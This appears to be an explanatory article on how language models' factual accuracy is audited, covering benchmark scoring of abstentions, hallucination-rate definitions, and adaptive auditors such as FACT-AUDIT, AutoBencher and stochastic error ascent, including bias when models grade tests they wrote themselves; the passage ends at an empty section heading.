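# Adaptive auditing of factual accuracy in language models, from short answers to long texts

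## What a factual audit measures and why some audits adapt

A factual audit measures how often a language model's statements are true. Someone asks the model questions, checks its answers against reliable sources and counts the errors. Many audits use the same fixed list of questions for every model. An adaptive audit chooses each new question based on the model's earlier answers, so a mistake about one chemical compound, for example, can lead to more questions about similar compounds. The model being tested is called the target model. The system that picks the questions and collects the results is called the auditor, and it is usually built from other language models.

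### Accuracy and its neighbours

Factual accuracy is agreement between what a model asserts and how things are. People tend to call any inaccuracy a "hallucination", and they use the same word when a model strays from a document that a user asked it to summarise. Faithfulness means keeping to a supplied document, which differs from being accurate. If the document contains a mistake, a faithful answer repeats it, and silently correcting it makes the answer accurate on that point but unfaithful to the document.

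Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) test the two abilities separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a suite of four benchmarks built mostly at Google. In one item from the Grounding benchmark, the model gets a text on how American courts have read a budget rider about medical marijuana and must use only that text to say what the First Circuit concluded. The Parametric benchmark supplies no text, so the model must answer factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on Parametric (57.1% to 30.7%) but lower on Grounding (36.2% to 69.9%), so which model looks more factual depends on the test. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) add in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, that faithfulness tests partly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the given text.

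Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. It is neither a true statement nor a false one, so anyone who reports a single accuracy figure has to decide how to count it. In Cheng and colleagues' results, GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the Parametric questions. It answered 16.0% of all the questions correctly, which is about half of those it attempted.

Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still be well calibrated if it assigns low confidence to nearly all its answers. Abstention gives a rough yes-or-no measure of the same match, since ideally a model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest.

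The length of the answer also matters, because a short-form answer makes one checkable claim while a long-form answer makes many. A model asked who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* should simply name Tommy Morgan. One HALLUHARD question, by contrast, asks how survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until an event happens, handles incomplete observations and brings in explanatory variables. A useful reply runs to several paragraphs, and some of its sentences may be right while others are wrong. Fan and colleagues report that two annotators extracted more than 120 separate claims from ten replies to research questions of this kind.

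### One question's path through an audit

Every audit needs a source of questions, a target model, something to check the answers against, a way to check them, and a score. For example, asking a model the FACTS Parametric question about the boiling point of triphosgene and grading its answer involves all five.

Cheng and colleagues started from questions that reflect the interests of many users, favouring those on less common topics. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to get a provisional answer to each question, and kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported that answer. Three human annotators then independently checked each question and answer. For triphosgene, the resulting answer key (the reference answer for marking) was 206 °C, with anything from 203 to 206 °C acceptable.

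The target model answers the question without web access. A second language model, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, acts as judge. It receives the question, the key and the reply, and labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the reply and the key agree. A reply of "about 205 °C" would be correct, "240 °C" would be incorrect, and "I don't have a reliable figure" would count as not attempted. The judge grades each reply three times, and the benchmark averages the grades.

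The judge only compares the model's answer with the answer key and never looks up triphosgene, so a mistake in the key turns a right answer into a recorded error. A biased judge would cause similar errors, which is an obvious concern when one company's model grades its competitors. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the audited models ranked the same under both.

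Nobody can write an answer key in advance that covers everything a model might say in a long-form answer. A verifier therefore replaces the judge. It looks for evidence on each claim and decides whether the claim is true.

### What a score does with "I don't know"

The simplest score, accuracy, divides the number of correct answers by the total number of questions. An abstention counts the same as an error, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Attempted accuracy divides by only the questions the model attempted, so a guess helps only if its chance of being right is higher than the model's average so far. The choice between these scores can reverse a ranking. On FACTS Parametric, o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%, but GPT-5 led on attempted accuracy, 64.3% to 58.2%, because it declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 declined only 1.9%. o3 gave about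 one more right answer per hundred questions than GPT-5 and about ten more wrong ones.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a benchmark around this problem. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and leaves abstentions at zero:

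net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A guess with a chance c of being right earns c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when c is above one half. This penalty for wrong answers is fairly lenient, and a hospital would presumably want a harsher one.

The newest figures are on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, leads at its highest effort setting with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Three other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have 4% each, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has 8%.

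The explanation lies in the definition. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A reader who takes it for the share of all answers that are false will overestimate how often the model is wrong. For Fable 5.2, an accuracy of 79 and a net score of 67 imply about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. Those 12 are a little over half of the 21 questions that it did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding.

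An earlier pair of models shows the effect more precisely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured on the original questions, and a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Fable 5. The counts of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracies and hallucination rates.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
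|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 72.6% | 43 |
| A model that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score did not change. Its hallucination rate rose by nine points, partly because it made more errors and partly because the rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, and there were fewer of these. In the extreme case, a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%.

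A low rate is just as hard to interpret without the accuracy beside it, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. On the original questions, the lowest rate on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Anyone who builds an adaptive audit has to decide what counts as a failure before the search begins. Fable 5.1 fails about 24 of every hundred questions if only wrong answers count, and about 33 if every response other than a right answer counts. An auditor using the broader definition may spend much of its search finding refusals.

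### Fixed lists, filtered lists and adaptive audits

A static benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of questions, so scores are easy to compare and anyone can repeat the test. A well-known example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its questions are short, and each has a single undisputed answer that should not change over time.

FACTS Parametric is also a fixed list of questions, but Cheng and colleagues first filtered it for difficulty. They gave the candidate questions to five strong open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), without web search, and kept only the questions that none of the models answered correctly. They chose open-weight models so that the filter would not select specifically for the mistakes of the commercial models they planned to rank. After the human checks, 2,104 questions remained.

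Because of this filtering, Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4%, the top score in 2025, is its accuracy on questions that five other models got wrong. Its accuracy on what users ordinarily ask could be far higher. The filter also tends to select questions with faulty answer keys, because it counted a model as wrong whenever the model disagreed with Gemini's provisional answer. When all five models disagree with that answer, the answer itself may be wrong, so the human check that follows is essential.

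The list of questions doesn't change after the filtering ends. It reflects what five models got wrong in 2025, so if a newer model has different weaknesses, the questions may not test them.

An adaptive audit chooses questions based on the target's earlier answers. If the target misses the boiling point of triphosgene, the auditor might ask about phosgene and diphosgene, then about other properties of triphosgene. If those answers are right, the first error was probably isolated. If most are wrong, the auditor has found a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. FACT-AUDIT, for example, generates new tests from the ones a model has failed. Adaptive audits make models harder to compare, because two models that make different mistakes get different questions.

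### Why a fixed list is often not enough

Leakage is the most familiar reason to adapt an audit. Published questions and answers can end up in a later model's training data, and the model can then reproduce the answers without knowing anything else about the subject. Benchmark makers respond by holding questions back. Half of FACTS Parametric is private, and Artificial Analysis dropped all 600 published questions when it revised AA-Omniscience. When the new version launched in October 2026, it also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.991 and a mean difference of 0.2 points, as one would expect when the public questions had only just come out. The comparison is more useful as a baseline, because a later gap would point to leakage. An auditor that writes its questions after the target's training has ended mostly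 avoids the problem.

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates them. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA in 2025. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably faulty, so scores can rise by only about two more points, and many of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, Fan and colleagues put the hallucination rate of the GPT-5 family at around 1%, even without web search.

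Those models still make things up. On HALLUHARD's 950 opening questions and their follow-ups, in law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without. Some of the difference from the LongFact results comes from HALLUHARD's stricter standard. Outside the coding questions, a claim fails if the source the model cites does not exist or does not support it. But much of the difference probably comes from the topics, since LongFact's are covered thoroughly on the web and HALLUHARD's are chosen to be obscure.

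A benchmark's makers can always write harder questions, but they have to keep doing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. The best net score on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 before the October 2026 revision, when Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

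Rare errors are a separate problem that a fresh list of questions does not solve. Suppose a target model reliably fails on a narrow kind of question that makes up one in 2,000 of those people ask. An audit of 1,000 random questions has a 61% chance of missing the weakness (0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61). A 95% chance of hitting it at least once takes about 6,000 questions, and a single hit looks like any other stray error. An adaptive auditor that finds one such failure, or guesses where to look, can ask twenty more questions of the same kind. If the target fails fifteen of them, the pattern is clear, but 75% is not the target's overall error rate, since most users would almost never encounter the weakness.

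## Writing new tests from past failures: FACT-AUDIT

One way for an adaptive auditor to choose its next question is to show a language model the target's mistakes and ask it to write another test that the target will probably fail. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics, coding and instruction-following. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to factual claims and audits 13 models. Its auditor has five agents, each with its own role and instructions. All five run on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

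### A claim to judge

FACT-AUDIT gives the target a claim, such as that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a single day, rather than an open question like "How fast can bamboo grow?" The target must label the claim "factual", "non-factual" or "not enough information", and then justify the label.

This is easier than answering from scratch in at least one way, since a model may recognise a fact that it could not recall unprompted. Guessing also works better with three possible verdicts than with an open question. The auditor treats "not enough information" as a verdict on the claim, which can be right or wrong like the other two, rather than as an abstention.

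Each test comes in one of three modes. In claim mode, the target gets only the claim and has to rely on what it learned in training. Evidence mode adds several passages, supposedly quoted from Wikipedia. Some support the claim, while others contradict it or have little bearing on it. A model may therefore do well in this mode by interpreting the passages correctly, even if it can recall few of the facts without them. In "wisdom of crowds" mode, the target gets an invented thread of social media comments and has to work out which of them are useful.

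### From ten seed tests to a search

The audit runs as follows:

1. The Appraiser starts from a taxonomy, a list of test scenarios under three headings: complex claims, fake news and social rumours. "Multi-step reasoning" is a scenario under complex claims, and "mismatched headline or caption" is one under fake news.
2. The Inquirer writes ten seed tests for each scenario. Each test has a claim, a mode, any evidence or comments that go with it, and a short note on what it is testing.
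3. The Quality Inspector compares the tests with a list of requirements and rewrites any that fall short. For evidence mode it also searches Wikipedia, as a rough check on the passages.
4. The target gives its verdict and justification. The Evaluator prepares a reference answer, compares the target's response with it and awards a grade from 1 to 10.
5. The test, the response and the grade go into a memory pool.
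6. The Prober reads earlier tests from the pool, with their grades, and writes a new one that it expects to earn a grade below 3. The target answers it, the Evaluator grades the answer, and the result joins the pool. This can go on for up to 30 rounds in each scenario.
7. The Appraiser looks at the average grade in every scenario and at some of the failures. It then either proposes a new scenario or declares the taxonomy complete. A further check rejects proposals that are unimportant or too close to an existing scenario. A new scenario goes back to step 2, and the audit ends once the Appraiser has declared the taxonomy complete three times.

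The audit therefore adapts at two levels. The Prober changes the tests within a scenario, and the Appraiser changes the list of scenarios.

The Prober is instructed not to repeat topics from earlier tests. If a target fails on the growth rate of bamboo, the next test should be similarly difficult but about something else. This keeps the tests varied, and three professional fact-checkers rated them as more diverse than those of two existing benchmarks. Avoiding repeated topics also means the auditor rarely asks the near-identical questions that would show whether a mistake about bamboo was a one-off.

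An audit of one target costs about $25 and takes six hours, according to Lin and colleagues.

### The mathematics behind the search

The search borrows from importance sampling, a statistical method that is useful for studying rare events. Let x be a test and let F(x) measure how badly the target does on it. The usage distribution, p(x), describes how often each kind of question occurs in the use one cares about. The average failure in that use is

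(1) average failure = Σ p(x) F(x), summed over all possible tests

Since random tests from p(x) seldom hit a rare failure, the auditor can draw its tests from a proposal distribution, q(x), which favours likely failures, and then weight each result to undo the favouritism:

(2) average failure ≈ (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), for N tests drawn from q(x)

For example, if one kind of claim makes up 1% of use but half of the audit, each failure on it counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure.

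The adaptive step is a rule for changing the search. Write Θᵢ for the taxonomy in round i and M for the memory pool:

(3) Θᵢ₊₁ ~ π(Θᵢ₊₁ | Θᵢ, M)

The next taxonomy depends on the current one and the target's record so far, with some randomness. π stands for whatever GPT-4o writes in response to the Appraiser's prompt.

These equations explain the idea of the search, but the published scores don't follow from them. Lin and colleagues treat all tests as equally likely under p(x), which doesn't match how people use models. Their main metric also leaves out the weights in equation (2) and is just the target model's failure rate on the tests GPT-4o wrote for it.

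### Marking the reasons as well as the verdict

The Evaluator must not give more than 3 out of 10 if the verdict is wrong. The same ceiling applies if the verdict is right but the justification is poor. A grade of 3 or below counts as a failure, a threshold that AutoDetect had used before. Three metrics follow:

- Insight mastery rate (IMR) = tests with a grade of 3 or below / all tests
- Justification flaw rate (JFR) = tests with a right verdict but a poor justification / all tests
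- Grade = the average grade over all tests

The name "insight mastery rate" is confusing because a high value is bad for the target. "Insight" here refers to the auditor's insight into the target's limitations. A failure has either a wrong verdict or a poor justification, so subtracting JFR from IMR gives the share of tests with a wrong verdict.

GPT-4o, the target model, correctly judged the 35-inch bamboo claim to be factual but made an error in its justification. The test was in evidence mode, and one passage put the growth of certain species at up to 91 cm, or 36 inches, in a day. GPT-4o wrote "35 inches (91 cm)", combining the figure in the claim with the metric figure in the evidence, but 35 inches is 35 × 2.54 = 88.9 cm. The Evaluator gave the answer a 2, so it counts towards both IMR and JFR, although an audit that recorded only verdicts would have passed it.

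A score of 2 seems harsh for an error of about two centimetres. The Evaluator also criticised the answer for neglecting the special conditions such growth requires, although GPT-4o had mentioned ideal conditions and specific tropical climates.

A verdict is a single claim, which a model can get right by luck or for bad reasons. A justification makes several more claims, any of which may be false, so grading it is a first step from short-form answers towards long-form ones. This is a small step, because the Evaluator gives the whole response a single grade without listing the claims in the justification or looking each one up. A reader therefore can't tell from a grade of 2 how many statements were wrong.

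The grade also doesn't separate false answers from incomplete ones. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a rumour that a private organisation had built a secret moon colony for celebrities. It correctly pointed out that there was no credible evidence and that the commenters were sceptical. The Evaluator still gave it a 3, partly because it had not compared the story to an earlier hoax about Mars, as the reference answer had. Claude's answer counted as a failure even though it contained nothing false, so JFR is not a rate of false statements.

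Later work supports grading justifications, but suggests caution about relying on a single reference answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false claims that misrepresented real scientific papers. With the full paper and detailed instructions, GPT-5 correctly called a claim incorrect in 74.6% of runs, but its reasoning matched the human expert's on only 32.1% of the claims. When Ghafoor and colleagues checked the lines of reasoning individually, they accepted 81.6% of GPT-5's as matching the expert's or otherwise valid. Many of the differences were good arguments that the expert hadn't made, and an evaluator that marks down every departure from its reference would count some of them as failures.

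### What the audit found

The 13 targets were ten open-weight models, including members of the Llama and Qwen families, and three proprietary ones, all from 2023 or 2024. GPT-4o had the lowest overall IMR at 12.02%, and Llama2-13B had the highest at 57.28%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 24.34% of its tests and Gemini-Pro 27.25%. Each target faced its own set of between 810 and 1,200 tests, so these rates are not directly comparable.

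Complex claims were generally harder than fake news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, failed 32.71% of the complex claim tests and 15.00% of the fake news tests. Differences between subjects could be just as large. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, failed 52.73% of tests about politics but 24.32% of those about healthcare. A single overall rate hides these differences, and finding them is probably the best use of an audit like FACT-AUDIT.

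Lin and colleagues also audited three of the models in one mode at a time. All three did worst in claim mode and best in evidence mode. Llama3.1-8B's IMR dropped from 68.80% with the claim alone to 38.16% with evidence, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 48.86% to 20.83%. The table shows GPT-4o's results, along with those from the main audit, where the agents chose each test's mode. The last column is JFR divided by IMR.

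| GPT-4o as target | IMR | JFR | Failures that had the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose the mode | 12.02% | 3.55% | 30% |
| Claim only | 23.05% | 16.67% | 72% |
| Evidence | 10.61% | 8.77% | 83% |
| Wisdom of crowds | 15.40% | 8.51% | 55% |

The rows describe different audits with different tests, so the lower three are not a breakdown of the first. This is why GPT-4o's JFR can be 3.55% in the first row but above 8% in each of the other three, which would be impossible if the first were their average. The results for complex claims confirm that the audits differ. GPT-4o's IMR on these claims was 14.05% in the main audit, but ranged from 16.33% to 25.83% in the single-mode audits.

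That explains how the figures can differ, but not why fixing the mode should more than double the rate of poor justifications. There may also be a reporting error. In the main audit, GPT-4o's overall JFR doesn't quite match the average of its results in the three categories of claim, weighted by the number of tests. That average is 3.93%, and the same method reproduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall figure. An appendix also gives the share of GPT-4o's failures with a right verdict as 72.30% overall, even though the shares for the three categories are all below 31%. The 72.30% is almost exactly the share in the claim-only audit, so it may be in the wrong place.

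GPT-4o's JFR depends heavily on how the auditor picks the mode. When GPT-4o failed a test with evidence, it had usually reached the right verdict, but when it failed a test in the main audit, it usually had not.

### Why the failure rate fell during the search

A search for failures should get better at finding them as it learns about the target. In FACT-AUDIT, IMR fell with more probing rounds and eventually levelled off. AutoDetect showed the opposite pattern, with the targets' average scores dropping as the search continued. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors rose with the number of search steps for every model tested.

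Lin and colleagues' explanation is that more tests evaluate the target more comprehensively, which makes it possible to pick out the cases that reflect its real weaknesses. This could explain why the rate levels off, since a rate based on a few tests is noisy and settles as more come in. But it doesn't explain the direction of the change, because noise should make the early rate too low about as often as too high.

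The Prober's instructions may partly explain this. It has to avoid topics it has already covered and write claims that a human fact-checker with common sense could settle. Both rules lead it away from the obscure facts on which a target is most likely to fail. Some of the early failures were probably also due to a bad reference answer or a harsh grade, and a new test modelled on one of those is not especially likely to be difficult.

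The search can keep finding failures while the rate falls. If a target fails four of ten seed tests and then five of the next twenty, its IMR falls from 40% to 30%, but the auditor has five more failures to study. The falling rate does suggest that the Prober's tests were easier than the seeds. To find out whether the adaptation helped, one would have to compare the Prober's tests with the same number of new tests written without knowledge of the target's failures.

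The fall is also awkward for the theory. Lin and colleagues argue that their method converges faster than drawing tests from p(x), and the argument assumes that each update makes the auditor at least as likely to pick tests that the target fails. If all tests are equally likely under p(x), the failure rate should then rise or stay level from one update to the next. (Whether the bound they derive from this holds is a separate question.)

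The evidence is better for the other kind of adaptation, updating the taxonomy. In the audit of Qwen2.5-72B, the Appraiser generated eight scenarios that were not in the initial taxonomy and on which the model did worse than its average. One of them, "aggregated statistical reasoning", was one of the two hardest scenarios for complex claims.

### GPT-4o as examiner and candidate

GPT-4o wrote the tests, prepared the reference answers and graded the responses. It also ranked first among the 13 models tested, with about half the failure rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may well have been the best of them at this task, but the audit is weak evidence of that because GPT-4o was graded by itself on tests it had written.

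Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o can introduce bias, and they took several precautions. Three instances of GPT-4o vote on each reference answer, and another instance checks the result. The three fact-checkers also reviewed a sample of 600 items. They judged 97.17% of the claims worth checking and approved 90.33% of the reference answers, 89.02% of the grades and 87.00% of the evidence passages.

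These figures are respectable for an automated system, but an expert would still reject roughly one grade in ten. GPT-4o failed about one test in eight, so for the strongest targets, bad grades are about as common as the failures the audit is meant to count. Bad grades matter much less for Llama2-13B, which failed more than half of its tests.

To check the seed tests, Lin and colleagues replaced the ones GPT-4o had written with human-written ones from an existing dataset called Pinocchio. The results hardly changed. GPT-4o's IMR went from 14.05% to 14.24%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 38.97% to 39.62% and Llama3.1-8B's from 55.24% to 55.83%. GPT-4o's 14.05% is its result for complex claims, so the comparison seems to cover only that category. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's seeds didn't distort the scores much. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the process, because GPT-4o still wrote the follow-up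 tests and graded the answers.

The reference answers are probably the bigger problem. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate benchmarks and then take them. Each model generally did better relative to the others on its own benchmark than on human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues separated three possible causes: the wording of the questions, their subject matter, and mistakes in the reference answers. These mistakes made up 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that has learned something false writes it into the reference answers, gives the same answer when it takes the test, and is marked correct.

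The same thing could happen in FACT-AUDIT. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly believes that a certain treaty dates from 1921. The reference answer will probably contain the mistake, so GPT-4o will pass when it is the model being tested, and a model that knows the correct date will fail. Having several instances of GPT-4o vote on the answer catches mistakes that only one instance makes, but not a mistake they all share.

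In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation benchmark and mark the results. Each model ranked itself first, so the bias was large enough to change rankings. It was larger when a model did both jobs than when it only wrote the test. Most of these experiments used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where models write in repetitive and recognisable ways, so the effect could be a good deal smaller in English fact-checking.

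Bias in the grading alone is harder to measure. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think that studies of self-preference often overstate it. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be unsure which answer is better, so it may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. With this control, about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant, though some bias remained.

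Whether a judge favours its own writing matters little in FACT-AUDIT, because GPT-4o can gain from making the same mistake as both examiner and test-taker, even if it grades every response in the same way. Its lead over the other models is therefore the least reliable part of the ranking. The order of the other 12 is more reliable, since none of them wrote the test questions.

The bamboo test is a reminder that the bias need not show up in every case. There, GPT-4o gave itself a 2.

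### An auditor that falls behind

Lin and colleagues also note that GPT-4o can take in little new information during an audit. If a country changes its prime minister after GPT-4o's training ends, the reference answer may name the old one, and a target with more recent knowledge will fail for naming the new one. The Wikipedia search helps only a little, because it is a rough check and applies only to tests in evidence mode. Lin and colleagues suggest letting the agents retrieve up-to-date documents.

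The problem grows as the targets improve. AutoDetect had already warned that weaknesses become much harder to find once a target is as capable as the agents testing it. GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models, so if it audited one of them, many of the "failures" it reported could be correct answers that it misjudged. Running the agents on a newer model would help, but the results would no longer be comparable with the published ones.

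FactArena, a successor by the same first author, addresses some of these problems. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 16 models. The judges come from several model families, and no judge may assess its own responses. The target models must also break a complex claim into smaller ones and extract evidence from a web search result before they reach a verdict, whereas FACT-AUDIT supplied any evidence itself. The judges compare two models' work at a time, and FactArena turns the wins and losses into a ranking. This removes the cut-off at a grade of 3, but a ranking doesn't show how often the models are wrong.

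## Searching a body of knowledge for what a model gets wrong

GPT-4o wrote FACT-AUDIT's tests and reference answers largely without consulting outside sources, so the audit could hardly test facts that GPT-4o couldn't produce itself. An auditor with a reference work is less restricted. It can pick a passage, write a question that the passage answers, and put the question to a target model without giving it the passage. Because the passage contains the answer, a fairly weak auditor can test a stronger model.

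Choosing the passages is the hard part, because Wikipedia has millions of articles, too many to ask about them all. The auditor therefore uses the target model's earlier mistakes to decide where to look next.

### Looking for difficult topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches by topic. GPT-4 proposes five topics in a broad field such as history, retrieves Wikipedia articles on each, and writes a small set of questions and answers from them. After the target model answers the questions, GPT-4 receives the model's accuracy on each topic (for example, 0.9 for events in the Second World War and 0.7 for the history of science) and proposes five more topics that it predicts will be harder. After eight rounds, AutoBencher picks the best topic and writes a larger set of questions about it. A run costs about $15.

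AutoBencher scores a topic higher if models make more errors on it, if their scores are more spread out, and if it ranks them in an unexpected order. It only considers topics whose Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views. One topic it found was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro had an average rank of sixth on existing economics tests but came 16th on Fordism.

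Li and colleagues also ran AutoBencher without showing GPT-4 the earlier accuracies. FACT-AUDIT lacks this comparison. The table gives the error rate of the best model on each set of questions.

| Questions | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-written tests | 10.3% | 5.6% | 40.0% |
| AutoBencher without earlier accuracies | 25.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Full AutoBencher | 44.0% | 32.1% | 47.5% |

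Both versions choose the best of their own proposals at the end, so the difference between them comes from the proposals. Seeing the earlier accuracies helped in all three subjects. In science, it more than tripled the error rate, and the questions written without it were much easier than the human-written ones.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) found a smaller benefit on a different task, testing whether meeting assistants answer faithfully and completely from a transcript. With 200 questions per method, an adaptive search produced a failure rate 2.6 percentage points higher than a list of questions written all at once.

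### Following errors through Wikipedia

A model may know the main points about a topic such as Fordism and still get most of the details in one paragraph wrong. Song and colleagues' method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), therefore searches 7.1 million Wikipedia documents for individual paragraphs where the model makes errors.

Let e(s) be the share of questions about paragraph s that the target gets wrong. Within a fixed budget of questions, the auditor wants a set of paragraphs S that makes

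Σ e(s), summed over the paragraphs in S

as large as possible. It can't know e(s) without asking the questions, so SEA uses similarity to past failures as a prediction. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the target does badly on one paragraph, SEA retrieves others with similar embeddings, has a language model write questions about them, and repeats the process with whatever the target fails next. The name comes from gradient ascent, a way of finding a maximum by repeatedly stepping uphill. SEA tries to climb towards parts of Wikipedia where the target makes more errors, and it is "stochastic" because it judges the direction from small samples.

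For each failure, SEA first retrieves similar documents and then searches within them for similar paragraphs. This way, it does not have to compare each failure with every paragraph in the collection.

SEA also records how it reached each paragraph. Suppose the target fails most questions about a paragraph on a Welsh branch line, and this leads SEA to ten paragraphs about other railways. SEA draws an arrow from the first paragraph to each of the ten. The arrows form a directed acyclic graph, so following them never leads back to the start. If the target also does badly on the ten, SEA keeps using the first paragraph to find new ones. If the target does well on them, SEA prunes the first paragraph from the graph and stops searching from it.

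The method depends on errors clustering by topic. The best evidence that they do is that errors rose during SEA's search for all eight target models. The early steps serve as a baseline for the later ones because the corpus and the way of writing questions stay the same. In FACT-AUDIT, where the Prober had to avoid earlier topics, the failure rate fell. The two audits differ in many other ways, but this contrast is what one would expect if errors cluster by topic.

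Across the eight models, SEA's questions had a mean error rate of 0.38, compared with 0.30 for AutoBencher's. Song and colleagues describe this as 26.7% more errors, a relative increase (0.38/0.30 ≈ 1.267). The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoBencher, which Li and colleagues designed to give up some difficulty in return for well-known topics and informative rankings. SEA can look for errors in any article, including those that almost nobody reads, and this alone might account for the difference of eight percentage points.

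As with FACT-AUDIT, the error rates of different targets are not directly comparable. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem differently. It picks people, places and works at random from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, regardless of the target's past errors. It then adjusts the accuracy for the difficulty of the questions, which it estimates from the popularity of each subject and the kind of fact requested. This reduces the disadvantage to a model that happens to get obscure subjects. However, because the subjects are picked at random, the benchmark doesn't follow up on the weaknesses it finds.

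Some of the errors SEA finds may not require a separate search for each model. Song and colleagues report that failures are correlated across model families, probably because the models' training data is sparse on the same topics. An auditor could start a new model's audit with the paragraphs on which earlier models failed.

### What "40.7 times more errors" counts

SEA reportedly finds 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), at 1/599 of the cost per error, but ACD has a different purpose. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model acts as a "scientist" that invents tasks for another model, or for itself. The scientist has no reference work, and its tasks range from logic puzzles to legal interpretation and creative writing. It keeps only the tasks it rates as "interestingly new" compared with the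 most similar earlier ones. When GPT-4o played both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 such tasks.

ACD searches for surprising successes as well as failures, and many of the failures don't involve facts. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but did not replace "dog".

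The comparison counts failed tasks for ACD, but for SEA it counts paragraphs on which the target got more than half of 25 questions wrong. The two methods also treat similar failures in opposite ways. If a target knows nothing about a railway that Wikipedia covers in 30 paragraphs, SEA could find all 30 and count each one, while ACD's scientist would probably reject a second task about the same railway because it wasn't new.

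The mismatch can also work against SEA. A paragraph needs at least 13 wrong answers to count, so a target could get 12 questions wrong on each of a hundred paragraphs without adding to the total. There is no obvious way to convert one count into the other.

The cost figure has the same problem, because it divides by the same counts. If both ratios come from the same runs, SEA spent about a fifteenth as much as ACD (599/40.7 ≈ 14.7), and the remaining factor of 40.7 comes from the way the errors were counted. SEA evidently collects factual errors in bulk cheaply. The comparison with ACD provides little evidence about whether SEA's search strategy is good, and the rise in errors over successive steps is better evidence for that.

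### Exploring and exploiting with a search tree

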